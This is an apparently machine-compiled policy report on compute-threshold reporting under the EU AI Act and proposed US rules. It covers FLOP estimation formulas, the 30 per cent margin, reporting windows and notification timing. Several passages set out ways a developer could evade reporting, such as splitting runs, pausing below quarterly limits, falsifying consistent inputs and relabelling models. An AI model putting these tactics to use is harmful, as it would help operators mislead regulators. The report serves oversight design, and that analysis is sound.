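# Aggregate reporting of AI compute: how time windows, cluster or chip totals and added noise affect what regulators can verify

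## What an aggregate compute report contains and what a regulator wants to check

In aggregate reporting of AI compute, a developer or data centre tells an authority how much computation it has performed, summed over time, chips or jobs, without sharing the underlying records. Authorities want these totals because some laws attach duties to an AI model once the computation used to train it passes a fixed number of operations. In principle, a total is enough to apply such a law, but how much an authority can check with it depends on how long a period it covers, whether it describes one chip or a whole site, and whether the operator has added random noise to protect trade secrets.

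### Operations, speeds and thresholds

Compute is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP is a total and FLOP/s is a speed, but the two are easily confused. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares a total of operations to the distance a car has travelled. In that comparison, FLOP/s is the car's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, an AI chip with a speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s, which performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Multiplying one chip's total over a training run by the number of chips gives a rough total for the run. Much of the imprecision comes from utilisation, the share of its theoretical peak speed that a chip achieves on average.

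Cumulative training compute is the sum of all the FLOP that count towards making one model, over every phase of its training. Sources disagree about which FLOP to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long initial run on a large body of data. In the cases they knew, fine-tuning, the later adjustment of a finished model, usually added about 1 per cent and at most about 14 per cent, excluding one small robotics model. Those percentages date from 2024 and may well be too low now. Other companies also often fine-tune the same model again afterwards. A recital of the EU's AI Act, by contrast, counts pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning.

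The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. Its provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents, among other duties. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for training a model. It also required anyone who possessed a computing cluster above a certain capacity in operations per second to report it, whether or not they used it for training. President Trump revoked the order on taking office.

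Legislators chose training compute because it tends to rise with a model's capabilities, because developers can estimate it before training starts, and because a high threshold spares small companies and universities. Nobody claims that it measures danger well. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research that equates algorithmic progress with doubling the training budget about every nine months, so the models that a fixed threshold catches become more capable over time. Both that article and Heim and Koessler treat the threshold as a filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. A model at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP falls below the threshold for the EU's presumption and a model at 1.01 × 10^25 falls above it, so an error of a few per cent in a report can change whether the presumption appears to apply to a model near the threshold, but not to one far above it.

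### An example cluster

A hypothetical site with 50,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s and running at 40 per cent utilisation, performs 50,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Multiplying that rate by the number of seconds in a period gives the site's total compute for the period.

| Quantity | Example cluster |
|---|---|
| One chip for one hour (a chip-hour) | 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP |
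| Whole cluster for one day | 1.73 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | 5.8 days |
| Time to reach 10^26 FLOP | 58 days |

These round numbers are illustrative and don't describe a real installation. At an assumed utilisation of 30 per cent, the cluster would need 7.7 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, and at 50 per cent it would need 4.6 days. A regulator who knows how many chips ran and for how long, but not their utilisation, can therefore estimate the total compute only roughly.

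The example cluster is modest by 2026 standards. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) puts frontier development near the scale of hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025, and growing. The largest sites are presumably bigger now. A site with 200,000 chips of the same kind as the example cluster's would reach the EU threshold in under a day and a half.

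### What the regulator wants to know

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) observes that nobody can verify or enforce compute thresholds and reporting duties without some view of how operators use their chips. The kind of view needed depends on whether a regulator wants to check a declared total, determine whether a given model exceeds the threshold, or find an undeclared run, meaning a training run missing from the reports. Baker and colleagues draw much the same distinctions for international agreements, where a "Verifier" checks the claims of a "Prover". They distinguish between checking whether a declaration is accurate, checking whether the declared activity complies with the agreement, and searching for undeclared activity.

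A declared total can differ from the number of operations the chips performed, because chips often repeat operations during training to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the case of an operator who declares a run of 10^25 FLOP when the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25 because of this recomputing. The declaration may be honest, since the lower figure counts only the operations that the training method requires, while the higher one counts everything the hardware did. On the example cluster, the difference is almost three days' work for the entire site. Before a regulator can compare a declaration with readings from the machines, somebody has to decide which operations the declaration should include.

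A compute total does not show how the compute was divided among models. The example cluster performs 1.21 × 10^25 FLOP in one week, which could train one model above the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP or ten models far below it, each using about a tenth of the total. A large site total therefore does not show whether any particular model exceeds the threshold. A site total below 10^25 FLOP can show that a model is under the threshold if it covers the whole of the model's training and none of that training happened elsewhere. However, training can continue into the next reporting period or move between sites, and a total for one site and one period cannot rule out either.

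A regulator has no reported figure to check for an undeclared run. The usual proposal is compute accounting, which compares what a site's chips could have computed with what the operator declares and can show. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how a developer might use it to prove that it has trained no model above some number of FLOP. The developer would show that none of its workloads contributed to such a run, and that together they use up the full capacity of its data centres. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) does not use FLOP, and instead applies a statistical test to a facility's electricity use to decide whether the site is running its declared workload or has replaced inference (running finished models for users) with a training run.

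Baker and colleagues point out that a regulator cannot check only the easiest question, because an operator with something to hide will target whichever check is least likely to catch it. The scheme therefore detects violations about as well as its weakest part, though they allow that a patient violator might instead spread small violations over several parts. In either case, even perfectly accurate declared totals are of little use if a company can leave a run out of them. A cluster unknown to the regulator will also not appear in any report from the clusters it knows, however detailed. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, therefore added monitoring of the chip supply chain to his scheme for inspecting known data centres.

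### How much detail to report

Whoever designs an aggregate report has to make three choices. The first is the reporting window, which is the period that each reported total covers. The second is whether to report a cluster total, which is one figure for all the chips in a connected installation, or a chip-level record, which is a separate figure or log for each chip. The third is whether to require exact figures or accept noisy ones. The noise may be added under differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits what a published figure can reveal about any one protected piece of the data.

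For a 90-day quarter, a cluster total is a single number, while an hourly record for each of the example cluster's chips is 108 million numbers. Anyone with the hourly record can add it up to get the quarterly total, but no one can recover the hourly record from the total. The detail a coarse report leaves out is therefore lost unless the operator keeps the underlying data for a later inspection.

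Existing proposals sit at different points in this range. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a hypothetical company that runs simulations and combines a month's worth of receipts into one statement that a set of chips did no AI work that month. Shavit's design requires far more from each chip. The chip's built-in software occasionally saves a copy of the model weights (the numbers that make up a neural network) held in its memory. Inspectors later examine a random sample of chips and check the copies against the developer's account of the training.

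Checking a pure compute threshold may not require that much detail. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that cloud providers already hold enough billing and basic technical data to estimate how much computation a workload has used, and probably to identify its type. A provider would need direct access to its customer's code and data to establish finer details, such as which data was used in training.

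### What finer records would give away

Developers have reasons to prefer the single number. Reiss, Wilkes and Hellerstein describe an operator's concerns outside AI in *Obfuscatory obscanturism*, which explains how Google prepared a month of activity records from a general-purpose cluster of about 11,000 machines for public release. They rank the total size of a company's computing resources among the worst things to disclose, because competitors, customers and suppliers could draw conclusions from it about the company's finances and capabilities. Hardware details are also sensitive, because a large operator may commit to particular components years ahead, and a rival who knew which ones could bid up their price. The records might also reveal unreleased products or give competitors a performance target.

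Google was releasing data to the whole world, a much larger audience than a regulator with a duty of secrecy. The argument is therefore weaker here, but it still applies because regulators' files can leak. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) supports monitoring AI workloads but warns that a badly scoped or insecure scheme could expose commercially sensitive information.

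These worries would carry over to AI training. A chip-level record reveals the number of chips. Daily cluster totals would show when a big run began, how long it lasted and when the site went quiet, which is a fair guide to when a new model might appear. Hourly totals would also start to show failures, because a fault that halts a run lowers the total for that hour. Hourly records for each chip would show which ones had stopped and how often.

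Less obviously, a compute total can also leak information about a model's design. Training compute depends on a model's architecture and training data, so a competitor who knew the exact total for a run and roughly how much data it used could estimate the model's size. Shavit lists three things a monitoring system must not reveal: the weights, the training data and the hyperparameters (the settings a developer chooses for a run). A FLOP total contains none of these, but it makes some of them easier to guess.

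Baker and colleagues think that declarations about who owns chips are less sensitive than declarations about how the owners use them, whereas Reiss and colleagues would take particular care to protect the number of chips a company owns. They disagree less than this suggests, because the usage declarations that Baker and colleagues have in mind would include model weights and training code. A total of FLOP alone reveals much less, and its sensitivity is probably closer to that of a chip count.

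Detailed figures are hard to disguise. An operator might multiply every chip's reading by a secret constant, so that a reader sees the pattern but not the magnitude. But Reiss and colleagues point out that anyone who can estimate the true value of one reading can recover the approximate size of all the others. For AI chips, an outsider could base that estimate on the peak speeds that manufacturers publish. Reiss and colleagues also list replacing the data with a summary, which is what an aggregate report does.

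### Why a check at start-up is not enough

A regulator cannot avoid the trade-off by checking only that the machines run approved software, because that check does not measure how much computation they perform. Many chips already support secure boot, which aims to guarantee that a chip will run only approved system software. Two chips in the example cluster could start up on the same day with the same approved software and pass the same check. If one then sits idle for 90 days while the other trains a model, the first will have performed 0 FLOP and the second 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

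Checks on the programs that a chip loads afterwards have a similar limit. Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), who work on robots and other embedded devices, note in *WarpGuard* that existing methods for graphics processors confirm that a program is unmodified when it loads but guarantee little about what it does next.

Secure boot could still be useful as a foundation. Baker and colleagues propose that the approved system software log what the chip does and sign the log, so that a regulator who trusts the start-up check has reason to trust the log too. Hardware could in theory go further and certify exactly which code and which model a chip is running. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) reported that existing chips lacked the firmware to do this, and that the added computing time at the largest scales was an unsolved problem.

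## The EU threshold: one cumulative figure per model with a 30 per cent margin

The EU's AI Act relies on one of the coarsest possible compute reports, a single total for each model that the developer calculates itself. Article 51 presumes that a model above 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore treats it as a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025, explain how a provider (the company that places the model on the EU market) should calculate the total. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

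The total is not limited to a reporting window. The Commission treats a model as the same model from the start of its large pre-training run through all later development by the same provider, including after release. A provider therefore can't get under the threshold by spreading the training over two quarters or two sites. But the Commission receives only the total, which does not show when or where the chips ran.

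As a rule of thumb, a company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider in its own right if the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original model poses systemic risk and the company can't find out or estimate that figure, the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The example cluster would perform that much computation in just under two days.

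### What the provider must notify

Under Article 52, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold, or of it becoming known that the model will pass it. The Commission expects providers to know early, because they allocate computing resources before a large run begins. They should estimate the cumulative total before pre-training starts and notify if the estimate meets the threshold. If it doesn't, they should track actual and expected compute during training and afterwards, in case the total later passes 10^25.

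The notification should give the estimate in FLOP to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and describe how the provider arrived at it. The guidelines do not call for separate entries for the number of chips, running time or utilisation, although a description of the method could well include them. Without those figures, the Commission cannot repeat the calculation.

A provider that notifies the Commission can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can itself classify the model as posing systemic risk and fine the provider. It can also designate a model below the 10^25 FLOP threshold on other grounds, and the duties then apply to that model too.

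### Two ways to calculate the total

Providers may use any method of estimation, and the guidelines describe two. The first starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the time they run in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s and U the average utilisation. If the chips are of several types, H is an average weighted by the number of each type. In one of the European Commission's worked examples, an image model took 200,000 chip-hours to train on Nvidia A100s, or 7.2 × 10^8 chip-seconds. At an assumed peak of 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s and a utilisation of 50 per cent, its training compute is about 10^23 FLOP.

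The formula holds only while the number of chips stays constant. If the number changes, the provider applies the formula to each period separately and adds the results. If the example cluster trains a model on all 50,000 chips for four days and then on 30,000 for three more, the first period contributes 6.91 × 10^24 FLOP and the second 3.11 × 10^24, for a total of 1.002 × 10^25, just above the threshold. A provider who instead used the plain average of the two chip counts, 40,000, for all seven days would get 9.68 × 10^24 and conclude that the model was below the threshold.

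Utilisation is usually the hardest of the four inputs to know in advance. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts the usual range for language models at 20 to 60 per cent. Peak speed can also cause errors, because it depends on the number format. A chip typically performs about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers. The guidelines count every operation equally, whatever its precision, so a provider has to use the peak speed for the format in which it trained.

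The second method starts from the model's architecture. For large language models in which every parameter (one of the numbers that training adjusts) takes part in every calculation, the guidelines give this approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, the fragments of words that the model processes. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, takes about two, and the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about four. A model with 100 billion parameters would reach 10^25 FLOP after about 16.7 trillion tokens. D counts a token each time the model processes it. In one of the Commission's examples, the model trained on 61 billion distinct tokens 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion.

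The approximation can be close. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare the simple formula's 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP with 4.06 × 10^25 from a more detailed calculation, a difference of about 6 per cent. For "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, P should include only the active parameters, because counting all of them would overstate the compute.

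It can also miss most of the work if the model generates its own training material. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing one move during self-play took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took about 10^11. Although AlphaGo Zero is not a general-purpose model, the same difficulty arises with a language model that learns from its own attempts at problems. The provider then has to count the compute used for generation and for training separately.

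### What belongs in the total

The formulas are of little use until the provider decides which work to count. The European Commission's general rule is to include all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The Commission gives the following examples of what to include and what to leave out.

| Kind of work | Counts | Need not count |
|---|---|---|
| Training itself | Compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters | Recomputing activations (intermediate results) to save memory |
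| Synthetic data | Generating data that is not publicly accessible, including samples the provider discards | Generating publicly accessible data; failed experiments whose results the provider discards |
| Other models | Training the weights that the provider merges into the model or uses as its starting point | Training the parent model in distillation, where one model learns from another; training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers |
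| Testing and research | | Evaluations, attempts to provoke harmful behaviour, and exploratory research |

The same operations on the same chips may or may not count towards the total, depending on what the provider later does with the output. A provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the 10. It need not count any of that compute if the samples were part of a failed experiment and it trains on none of them.

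Erben and colleagues favour excluding the generation of reusable synthetic data. They argue that such data remains useful for training other models, much like a human-written dataset, and that an auditor would struggle to establish which model produced it. The Commission followed the Act's recital, which counts synthetic data generation, but made an exception for publicly available data. This rule fits the Act better but makes the total harder to check, since the discarded samples may no longer exist.

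A raw count of the operations on a set of chips will therefore differ from the legal total. Suppose that the chips used for a model perform 1.40 × 10^25 FLOP, of which 0.25 × 10^25 is recomputation and 0.20 × 10^25 is evaluations and abandoned experiments. Deducting these leaves 0.95 × 10^25, which is below the threshold. If the provider also merged in weights from another model that took 0.10 × 10^25 to train at a different site, the legal total rises to 1.05 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. Counters on the first site's chips could not record the compute used to train that other model, or to generate synthetic data that the provider bought as a service from another company's model.

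The reported total also depends on how the provider calculates utilisation (U). A provider may compare the number of tokens its chips process per second with the theoretical maximum. That figure leaves out recomputation, because repeating a calculation does not process any more tokens. A utilisation figure that counts every operation on the chip would include it. The guidelines say that such work "need not" be included, which seems to allow a provider to include it anyway, so two providers could do identical work and honestly report different totals.

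### The 30 per cent margin

The European Commission accepts an estimate if it is, "in the providers' best judgement", accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure. Providers must document their assumptions and the uncertainty. If a provider reports R, the true total can lie anywhere between 0.7R and 1.3R.

A reported figure R shows that a model is under the threshold only if 1.3R is at most 10^25, which means R is at most 7.7 × 10^24. It shows that the model is over the threshold only if 0.7R is greater than 10^25, which means R is greater than 1.43 × 10^25. If R falls between those two values, the model could be on either side of the threshold. This undecided range extends further above 10^25 than below it because the margin is a percentage of the reported figure and so grows with it. If the Commission had set the margin at 30 per cent of the true total instead, the range would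 run from 7.0 × 10^24 to 1.3 × 10^25.

| Reported total | Possible true total | What it shows about the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 7.0 × 10^24 | 4.9 × 10^24 to 9.1 × 10^24 | Under |
| 9.0 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25 | Undecided |
| 1.2 × 10^25 | 8.4 × 10^24 to 1.56 × 10^25 | Undecided |
| 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.05 × 10^25 to 1.95 × 10^25 | Over |

On the example cluster, the undecided range covers every model that takes between about 4.5 and 8.3 days to train. Most frontier models are probably far above it, and the largest runs in the study's data already used several times the threshold. The margin matters for smaller developers and for models that are older or deliberately designed to use less compute. Rounding to two significant figures adds little uncertainty, although a reported figure of exactly 1.0 × 10^25 could come from an estimate slightly above or below the threshold.

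In practice, whether a provider notifies depends on its own best estimate. A company that honestly estimates 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP has no duty to notify yet, even though the true total could be as high as 1.29 × 10^25. The Commission should therefore expect notifications only of estimates in the upper part of the undecided range, above 10^25, and would have to ask for those in the lower part.

### Comparing two estimates of the same run

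The Commission lets a provider choose either the hardware method or the architecture method. Erben and colleagues would have required both, so that a regulator could check one against the other. They compared the two estimates for 23 models whose developers had published enough information. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. Earlier research they cite found that the methods usually agree and differ by at most a factor of 2, even when researchers had to guess some inputs.

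Even the average gap can change the result near the threshold. Suppose one method gives 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP and the other 1.19 × 10^25, 1.4 times as much. A provider free to choose could report the first and stay under the threshold. Erben and colleagues propose using the geometric mean (the square root of the two figures multiplied together), which here is 1.006 × 10^25, just over the threshold. An annex to the same study recommends the harmonic mean instead, which would give 9.9 × 10^24, just under it. An average removes the provider's choice, but it doesn't establish which estimate was closer to the truth.

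For detecting false reports, Erben and colleagues suggest a much looser test, which would treat a gap of more than 10 times between the two estimates as evidence of non-compliance. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of 2, so a regulator who found a gap between 2 and 10 times would have grounds for questions but only a weak case. For example, a provider whose true total was 5 × 10^25 FLOP could give an honest architecture estimate and a false hardware estimate of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, a gap of only 5.6 times.

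A provider would be harder to catch if it falsified both inputs. Halving the reported number of tokens and the reported running time halves both estimates, so they still agree. Erben and colleagues accept that comparing a provider's own figures cannot detect this kind of fraud, and that a direct check would require giving the authority or a trusted third party access to the hardware. They suggest further comparisons that would make false figures harder to keep consistent. The regulator could estimate compute from the energy used in training, or from the model's scores on standard tests, since a model that performs unusually well for its declared compute should be examined more closely. It could also consult cloud providers' records, though these give only an upper bound.

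Erben and colleagues would choose the hardware estimate for regulation if they had to prefer one method, because it is simple, works for any training technique and reveals less than a parameter count and dataset size. They also favour totals over detailed logs. At 100,000 chips, a hardware failure occurs about every 30 minutes, and they consider a log for every chip unwieldy to submit. They would let providers report the average number of chips taking part, the average utilisation and the total running time. Failures seem to reduce the accuracy of these figures only slightly. During the training of Llama 3, chips failed about every three hours, and the estimated effect on utilisation was about 1 per cent. However, averages can't separate one activity from another on the same chips, so hardware totals are hard to adjust for the activities the Commission excludes.

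### Six points at which a provider could notify

A provider's compute estimate becomes more certain as training approaches, but later notification gives the regulator less time to prepare. Erben and colleagues set out six moments at which the duty to notify might begin.

| Point | Usual timing | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Infrastructure planning | 3 to 12 months before training | Very uncertain estimate |
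| 2. Architectural design | 1 to 3 months before | Still substantial uncertainty |
| 3. Scaling experiments (smaller trial runs) | 2 to 6 weeks before | The method may still change |
| 4. Commitment of resources to pre-training | Up to 2 weeks before | Little time for the regulator |
| 5. Start of training | First day | The provider has already committed large resources |
| 6. End of training | Usually 2 to 6 months after the start | Too late for prevention |

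They recommend the fourth. By then the provider has fixed the configuration and can estimate the compute confidently, but has not yet used most of it. Their timing is not entirely consistent, since they also give three to four weeks before training in the study's summary. They want a fuller report when training ends and another when the model is final, because the early figure is only a forecast.

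The Commission comes close to the fourth point by telling providers to make their estimate before pre-training. But the two weeks allowed for notification can eliminate the advance warning. If the provider of a model on the example cluster completes its estimate the day before training begins and then takes the full two weeks, the cluster will have performed more than 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP by the time the notification arrives. The model would have passed the threshold over a week earlier. On a larger cluster, the run could be well advanced by then.

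A developer may also update a model continuously instead of training it in separate runs, in which case there may be no single moment when it commits the resources. Erben and colleagues suggest that the duty should then begin when the developer commits to a training programme that it expects to pass the threshold within a set time.

### Enforcement and the state of the threshold

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them during the first year. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms that the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

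The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. One group concerned safety, security, external evaluations and the monitoring of released models, and the other concerned copyright and summaries of training data. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters that the first group went to about ten companies with the most advanced models, including OpenAI and Anthropic. As Mondaq describes them, neither group covered compute figures, and there is no public sign that the Commission has yet challenged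 a provider's FLOP estimate.

The Commission could probably obtain compute figures for models whose providers never notify it. The AI Act requires providers to keep technical documentation that includes the computing resources, training time and energy used for a model, and Erben and colleagues point out that the Commission can request it. This duty also covers general-purpose models below 10^25 FLOP, except qualifying open-source ones. The figures may need adjusting, however, because the Commission defines training compute more narrowly for models without systemic risk, as the compute that directly contributes to updating parameters. A provider's documented figure could therefore leave out compute used to generate synthetic data, which counts towards the threshold.

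The threshold still appears to be 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can change it through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, and Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10^26 so that the AI Office could concentrate on a manageable number of frontier models. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update, with tens of models expected to pass the existing figure in the following months, but that the Commission had not committed to one. The Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the AI Act in July 2026, did not change the timetable for the rules on general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*. The European Commission's page for the guidelines listed no revised version in May 2026.

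Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would take many models out of the rules, but reports near the threshold would still be inconclusive. With the same 30 per cent margin, regulators could not tell from a reported figure between 7.7 × 10^25 and 1.43 × 10^26 FLOP whether a model had crossed the threshold. That range is equivalent to about 45 to 83 days' work on the example cluster.

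## The US proposal for quarterly reports: how the reporting window limits what can be checked

The EU's figure covers a model's whole development, however long that takes, whereas the United States planned to make companies report every quarter. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, directed the Secretary of Commerce to collect information from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning large, broadly trained models that could pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. The order also required owners of large computing clusters to report each cluster's location and computing power. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, sent developers a first mandatory survey in January 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September.

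### What the proposed rule asked for

The proposal appeared in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September, and the public had a month to comment. A US company would have to email BIS each quarter if it was carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned to do so within six months. The same rule would apply to acquiring or building a cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second and network links above 300 gigabits per second. Notices would be due on 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January. Each would have to list plans for the next six months, so a run planned well ahead would appear in two notices in a row.

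The notice only had to identify the activity, not give a compute total. BIS would then send questions, which the company had 30 days to answer. The questions had to cover the company's training activities and security, who held the model weights, and the results of red-teaming (structured attempts to find a model's flaws). The list was not exhaustive, so BIS could also have asked for FLOP figures, but it did not have to. The 10^26 threshold applied to a whole training run, however many quarters the run lasted, so a company could not avoid it by training across the end of a quarter.

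A company might have avoided reporting a model by dividing its training into stages. The proposal defined a training run as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power", which included pre-training and fine-tuning. It did not say whether successive stages of training one model counted as a single run. If pre-training takes 8 × 10^25 FLOP and a later round of reinforcement learning (training on scored attempts at tasks) takes 4 × 10^25, the model's total is 1.2 × 10^26. The company could still argue that neither run was large enough to report.

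The cluster threshold would not have covered that gap. The example cluster's theoretical peak is 5 × 10^19 operations per second, half the threshold, but it can complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 58 days. At the same 40 per cent utilisation, a cluster just below the threshold could complete such a run in 29 days, or three in a quarter. If the owner left those runs out of its notices, BIS would have no record of the cluster that might lead it to ask about them.

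### Objections and the end of the proposal

In its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule*, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, did not object to the quarterly schedule. Its main complaint was that compute is a poor measure of risk, because a model trained with less compute may be more capable and more dangerous than one trained with more. It wanted thresholds based on performance instead. These could be a better guide to danger, but they would be hard to combine with six months' notice, because nobody can measure a model's performance before training it.

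The think tank also argued that the rule would burden open-source projects, where it is often unclear who owns or possesses a model. This seems a weaker objection at 10^26 operations, because an informal group of volunteers could hardly afford a run of that size. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms.

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. BIS does not appear to have issued a final rule. The AGORA policy database entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) lists the proposal as not finalised, but it relies on a copy from November 2024. BIS based its power to collect the information on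 the Defense Production Act, which the revocation did not repeal, so a later administration could probably propose a similar scheme without a new law.

### What US law requires now

No federal law appears to require companies to report compute totals at regular intervals. President Trump's 2026 order on advanced models, Executive Order 14409, relies on voluntary cooperation. According to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*, it asks developers to submit certain models for government review 30 days before release. Most of the training is done by then, whereas the BIS notices could have arrived before training began.

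The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House in July 2026, would be mandatory and uses the same figure of 10^26 operations. The bill (House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification by the developer. This would close the gap in the BIS proposal, which counts each training run separately rather than the model's total compute. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes registration, annual audits and incident reports, but no regular reporting of total compute. Congress has not passed the bill. Lau, Frame and colleagues, in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), reported on 1 December that Representative Trahan was reworking it, possibly without her Republican co-author.

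Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as closely related state laws. It says they and the bill all cover independent audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. None of the three appears to require periodic compute totals, but the evidence is thin because a summary of a federal bill would not list every duty in the state laws.

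The US government still regulates computing capacity. Since 19 November 2026, a BIS export rule has applied to chips for data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule can count several data centres together towards its threshold if they are networked to work as one. A capacity threshold concerns what the chips could do at any moment, so it has no reporting window and cannot show how much training they did.

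### What a quarterly total can miss

A future scheme could require a compute total for each quarter, which the BIS proposal left out. The example cluster can perform 1.56 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. A company could therefore start a run of 10^26 FLOP just after one report and finish it a month before the next.

Comparing each quarterly total with the threshold is the simplest test, but it can miss a large run. Suppose a company trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which takes the example cluster 69 days, and uses the site for nothing else. If the run begins about 35 days before the end of a quarter, each of the two quarterly totals is 6 × 10^25, below the 10^26 threshold. With 90-day quarters, the test would miss the run on about 46 of the 90 possible starting days.

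A company could also exploit the test by stopping work each quarter at 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP. Over a year, it could put almost 4 × 10^26 FLOP into a single model without exceeding the limit in any quarter. This would be expensive, because the cluster would have to stand idle for more than a third of the year.

The same test would also raise false alarms, because the example cluster's reported total is 1.56 × 10^26 FLOP for any busy quarter, even one spent entirely on answering users' questions.

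Shortening the window makes this kind of test worse. The example cluster can perform only 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP in a 30-day month, so its monthly total could never exceed 10^26. A regulator could lower the limit proportionally, to 3.3 × 10^25 a month, but the cluster would then exceed it after a little over 19 days of any kind of work.

A running total for each model solves the problem. The company assigns the 6 × 10^25 FLOP in each quarter to the same model, and the regulator adds the two figures to get 1.2 × 10^26. If the reports didn't identify the model, the same figures could also come from two models trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP each. Testing every possible interval instead of calendar quarters would catch the 69-day run, but it would not show whether the compute trained one model or two.

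Daily totals would not settle this question, because a second run can start as soon as the first one ends. Even a gap between two periods of work is only weak evidence of separate runs, since a company can pause a run and later resume it from saved weights.

The labels are still only the company's claims, so a dishonest company could report the second half of its run as a new model. A regulator could make this harder by requiring the company to state, for each entry, which weights training started from. The company would then have to admit that its "new" model began as the old one or invent a different history, which an inspector could check against saved copies of the weights.

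### Daily, monthly and quarterly windows compared

The period each total covers is a separate choice from how often the company sends its figures. For example, a company could send 90 daily totals at the end of each quarter. The regulator would get detailed figures but wait up to three months for them. The comparison below assumes the company sends each total as soon as its window closes.

The delay in detecting a large model depends on how often reports arrive. In the example of the 69-day run, the model passes 10^26 FLOP after 58 days of training, which is 23 days into the second quarter. With quarterly running totals, the regulator finds out 67 days later, 55 days after training ended. With monthly running totals, it finds out after seven days, while the model still has almost five days of training left. With daily totals, it finds out within a day.

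Extra time to prepare the report can cancel the advantage of a monthly schedule. The BIS notices were due 15 days after the end of each quarter. If companies also had 15 days to prepare monthly totals, the regulator in this example would receive that month's total ten days after training ended.

If a model is equally likely to pass the threshold on any day, the average delay is half the interval between reports. For quarterly reports that is about 45 days, in which the example cluster could perform another 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A larger site, with 200,000 chips of the same kind, could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in two weeks and six such runs in a quarter.

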